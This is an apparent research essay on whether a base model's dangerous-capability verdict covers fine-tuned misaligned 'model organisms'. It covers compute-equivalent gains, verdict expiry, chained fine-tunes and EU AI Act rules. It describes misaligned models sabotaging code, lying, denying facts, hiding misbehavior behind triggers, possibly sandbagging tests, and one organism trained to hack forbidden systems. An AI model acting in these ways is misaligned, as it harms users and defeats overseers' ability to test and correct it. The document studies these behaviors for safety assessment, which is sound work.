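A capability verdict puts a limit on how likely a model is to succeed at a few very damaging acts if it tries. In a misuse case, the user decides to attempt the act and asks the model for help. When a model acts on its own, the chance that it tries depends on its propensities, and the researchers who built the misaligned model have deliberately raised that chance.

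Suppose a company has an AI system make 10,000 changes to its software. A misaligned fine-tuned model sabotages 2 percent of them, and reviewers miss a tenth of the sabotage, so 20 deliberate flaws reach customers. The base model it was fine-tuned from has the same skill but sabotages nothing. Both would get the same score on a hacking test, and both could be far below the threshold.

The verdict still rules out some of the worst outcomes. If the base model can't break into a defended network even after being trained to do so, an organism with the same abilities won't do it on its own initiative. But many kinds of harm, such as giving a patient reckless advice or lying to a user, take no rare skill. Domingues and colleagues tested whether models would deny facts they had been told were true. Gemma 4 31B, which barely changed on most of the other behaviors, did this around 70 percent of the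 time before training and about 12 percentage points more often afterward.

Some developers now assess loss-of-control risk separately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's effect as "Limited" in four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. Low ratings in the first three wouldn't imply a low rating for loss of control, since a model could be useless to a bioterrorist and still resist correction. Fine-tuning for misalignment is most likely to change the loss-of-control rating. A base model's rating in that category may depend partly on its good behavior, so it doesn't carry over to a model fine-tuned to be misaligned, and neither does the argument about dangerous goals in Anthropic's recommendations.

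The makers of a model organism therefore need to measure its propensities as well as its abilities. The 240 unfinished sentences that Schreiber and Goldstein used are a reasonable start because they don't invite a harmful answer. But they test only what a model writes, and a model that writes about violence may behave quite differently when it has tools and a task. Ordinary tests can also miss misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a trigger was present.

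Opportunities to do damage are easier to control. A fine-tuned model that answers a few thousand test questions on a computer with no internet access can do very little damage, however misaligned it is. The same model working as a programmer inside a company might have thousands of opportunities a day, yet the base model's below-threshold verdict would be the same in both settings.

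## How long a verdict lasts and when a derivative needs its own

A verdict can go out of date even though the base model's weights don't change. It covers derivatives as long as V(B), the best score that any derivative within a budget B can reach, stays below the threshold T. V(B) can rise because the processor time, data and expertise that make up the budget all tend to get cheaper. A dangerous derivative that would have cost $200,000 to make when testing ended might cost $50,000 two years later, because someone has published a better training method or because a stronger model can now write the training examples. V(B) would then be higher for a budget of $50,000. Better software around the model also raises V(B).

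This growth matters less to a team that makes one organism by ordinary means. If the team uses only methods, data and tools that the testers allowed for, the verdict still covers its organism. The verdict's age matters when the team uses something newer, or when it publishes the weights, because other people can then train them with later methods.

### What an improvement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such improvements add. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better or having it choose among several answers. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into extra training:

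compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the improvement. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain, C′/C, was more than 20 on those tests.

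| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of fine-tuning, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% |
| Answering questions with a web browser | More than 13 | 0.01% |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% |
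| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None |

Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training would have. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a fourfold increase was grounds for a full new assessment.

The last row shows how a verdict can become outdated even if nobody retrains the model. Researchers described step-by-step prompting in 2022, and it worked on models that already existed. If someone had tested one of those models in 2021 by asking for answers directly, the reported score would soon have been too low.

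Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they don't have much confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions gave a more than 3,900-fold gain on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. Developers now build most of these techniques into their models before release, so a current model wouldn't gain as much from them again. The figures are therefore a poor forecast of next year's gains, but they show that a cheap technique can have a large effect. Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving headroom, which they call a "safety buffer".

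### Forecasting and retesting

Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, explains that a developer's professional test team that is more capable than lone amateurs can stay ahead of them as methods improve, because both can read the same published research. But the team stays ahead only while it keeps testing, since a verdict from August 2025 doesn't account for methods discovered later.

Clymer's remedy is to forecast improvements and retest. The developer treats a changing world as a series of short, roughly stable periods and repeats the tests for each one with the latest methods.

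Some invented numbers show how the two work together. If V(B) grows by g points a year, the verdict remains true for

(T − V(B)) / g years.

With a threshold of 60, a V(B) of 51 and growth of 6 points a year, the verdict lasts 18 months. If the best derivative scores 3 points higher than the testers found, it lasts only 12. At this growth rate, a developer that retests every six months needs a margin of 3 points for growth, plus whatever the tests might have missed. Growth is unlikely to be this steady, since one new technique can add several points at once, so a forecast is a poor substitute for retesting.

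Retesting is most useful when the developer can act on the result. Clymer's remedy assumes that the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where a developer that gets a worrying score can add safeguards, stop customers from fine-tuning the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies. It can still use a new test to warn the people who defend likely targets and to inform the next release.

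For an open-weight model, the forecast therefore has to be good enough before release and cover all the years in which people might use the copies. At 6 points a year, covering three years would take 18 points of headroom, but the model in the example has only 9.

If a later test overturns the verdict on the base model, researchers who have kept an organism private can delete it or guard it more heavily, as a company can with a closed model. They lose most of that control once they publish its weights.

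### Chains of derivatives

Publishing a derivative also lets other people build on the work that went into it. In a footnote to its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR mentions that a biology start-up might do major retraining for its own purposes and then release the weights for others to develop further. OpenAI's threat model did not include this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess it.

Suppose testers have shown that a base model stays below the threshold after any fine-tuning that costs up to $1 million. A start-up spends $600,000 training it on biology and publishes the model. A university laboratory spends $300,000 teaching the start-up's model to plan experiments and publishes the new version. Someone else then spends $200,000 fine-tuning the laboratory's model. Each of them spent less than $1 million, but the final model has had $1.1 million of fine-tuning, so the verdict doesn't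 cover it.

In general, if the steps cost b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, the base model's verdict covers the last derivative when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The last person in the chain pays only for the last step, in this case $200,000 for a model that would otherwise have cost up to $1.1 million. An attacker much poorer than the one the testers imagined could therefore end up with a more dangerous model. Adding up the cost of every step is a cautious measure, because a later step can undo part of an earlier one. If the total exceeds B, the final model's ability is unknown and someone has to test it.

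Gains in ability can build up unnoticed in the same way. If each team compares its model only with the one it downloaded, every step may look harmless. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes a measure that avoids this. It adds up the differences between the original and altered models' scores on several broad capabilities, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall. If three teams in turn each raise a different capability by 4 points, the total distance from the original is 12. A measure of only the largest single change would still show 4.

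Whatever measure a team uses, it should compare the derivative with the model that the testers assessed. A team that can't find out how its starting model was made should either test that model as if it were new or go back to the original weights, which is usually easier.

### Similarly safe models in European law

European regulators have also had to decide when a changed model needs its own assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. They can use a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they comply. The code gives companies lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For example, a company can skip the six-monthly update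 of its report to the EU's AI Office if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.

A model can normally serve as a reference model only if a full assessment has found its risks acceptable, but a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

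Another model then counts as similarly safe with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from increases too small to matter.
- The company knows of no difference in features such as "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably add much to the risk.

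A derivative has to meet these conditions like any other model, and coming from the reference model does not by itself count toward meeting them. Including propensities is especially useful for misaligned organisms because the comparison is separate for each risk. The code lists four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model trained to flatter people might qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons, but it would have trouble qualifying on loss of control or manipulation because its makers changed its propensities on purpose.

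The benchmark condition is the weakest. If both models refuse most questions, their equal scores are weak evidence of what either could do. Samwald and colleagues require much more in a full assessment, where testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. For the lighter comparison, they ask the company to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

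They also account for verdicts expiring. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to put the dependent model through the full process. Its report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding. It must update the report if further training changes the model materially, or if better test methods suggest that the original assessment was badly wrong. The makers of a derivative need to know when the safety argument would stop holding, but the company only has to publish a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

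### When a modifier becomes responsible

The code's duties fall on a model's provider, and someone who fine-tunes another company's model isn't automatically the provider of the result. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only by making "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ when it isn't.

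These rules apply when someone other than the original company modifies the model. When the company trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the company's existing duties continue. Private research models are mostly outside the rules, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold, and that the Commission can enforce the duties with fines from August 2, 2026.

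The Commission justifies the line partly by arguing that, above it, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effect of smaller modifications. B would then be a third of the original training computation, which is a very large amount of fine-tuning for an assessment to cover. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behavior, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

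### What a computation test misses

The one-third test would miss almost every case described so far. A third of the processor time used to train gpt-oss would cost about $1.4 million, so an attacker who spent $1 million making the model as dangerous as possible would stay under that amount.

Misalignment fine-tuning uses far less compute still. Costa and Vicente's run on insecure code left Qwen3-235B clearly misaligned and took roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one ten-thousandth of the lower of the Commission's two fallback figures.

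Fine-tuning can also produce large gains in ability while staying below the test's compute threshold. The most compute-intensive fine-tune that Davidson and colleagues list used about 10 percent of the original training compute. Toolformer's used 0.1 percent, less than 1/300 of the threshold, and improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than 20 times would have.

The Commission's count also understates the computation behind skills copied from a stronger model. It includes the computation a company used to generate private training examples, but not the computation used to train the model that wrote them. At least on a natural reading, the guidelines also miss the combined effect of successive modifications by different companies. Three companies could each add a fifth of the original computation, for a total of three-fifths, and none of them would cross the line.

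The test is still practical, because anyone can estimate computation, while a rule based on dangerous-capability tests would burden thousands of people whose fine-tunes are harmless. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, and expects few current modifications to meet the criterion. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small fine-tune had made a significant change, but someone would have to notice the change first.

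Testing behavior directly would catch more. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing broad capabilities, but by that standard a model that improved at only a few tasks would not count as new, even if one of those tasks was dangerous. They also describe comparing two models' answers question by question, which can be limited to a single subject. That method is more sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, because a model that has lost knowledge of virology will also answer differently from the original. They note that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring changes in propensities for later work.

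Staying below the one-third line therefore helps a research team work out who has the legal duties, but it isn't evidence that the base model's verdict covers the team's organism.

### Deciding whether to rely on the verdict

A team can answer most of the relevant questions from its own training records and the base model's published assessment. It should answer them separately for each dangerous field, since a verdict may hold for biology but not for hacking.

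| Question | Rely on the verdict if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the testers score? | One that didn't refuse, and either fine-tuned on the task or far below the threshold | Score such a version of the base model |
| How much training has there been since? | The total, including other people's steps, is within what the testers covered | Test the organism, or restart from the assessed weights |
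| What did the training teach or reward? | Nothing in the dangerous field, and no answers about it from a stronger model | Give the organism a fresh assessment in that field |
| Does the organism use newer methods or tools? | The testers had equivalents | Test the base model and the organism with the new ones |
| Who will hold the weights? | Only people who can delete or secure them | Allow headroom for years of further improvement |

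If the assessment leaves a question open, the cautious choice is to assume the unfavorable answer. None of this covers propensities, which the team has to measure in any case.

Suppose a team wants to study a model that gives reckless medical advice. Its base model is the one from the invented example, with a biology threshold of 60. In tests ten months ago, the helpful-only version scored 42 and the version trained on the dangerous task scored 51. The team fine-tunes the base with standard LoRA on 7,000 conversations full of bad advice, all written by a weaker model. The team gives the model organism no tools and keeps the weights private.

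The team can rely on the verdict for cybersecurity if the testers were as thorough there. For biology, only the answer about the training data is in doubt, because medicine overlaps with biology. The team should search the conversations for material on pathogens and toxins, then give the organism and the helpful-only base model the same biology test. If the organism scores about 42, the verdict covers it. If it scores 48, the team should find out why, though the testers already found a derivative that did better and was still below the threshold. A score of 55 would mean the original search had missed something. The organism would then need its own assessment, and the base model's developer would need to know that the headroom was smaller than it seemed.

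Another team wants an agent that attacks computers it has been told to leave alone. The team trains the same base model on 2,000 multi-step hacking tasks, first on a frontier model's solutions and then by rewarding successful break-ins. This training might cost very little, but it directly teaches the dangerous ability. The base model's verdict therefore doesn't cover the fine-tuned model's hacking ability, even if the base model scored far below the threshold.

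This organism needs a fresh cybersecurity assessment, and the team should treat it as over the threshold until the results are in. The team should test it on tasks outside its training and record how often it succeeds on a single try and over many. Because the organism might hold back, the team should also test a well-behaved control model trained on the same tasks. The biology verdict still holds for factual questions, but the team should repeat any biology test that involves long tasks with tools, since hacking practice may have made the model more persistent in general.

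The team may be able to avoid most of this work. If it wants to study how a model ignores limits, and hacking is only the setting, it could train the same misbehavior on harmless office tasks, where the model might edit files the user has asked it not to touch.
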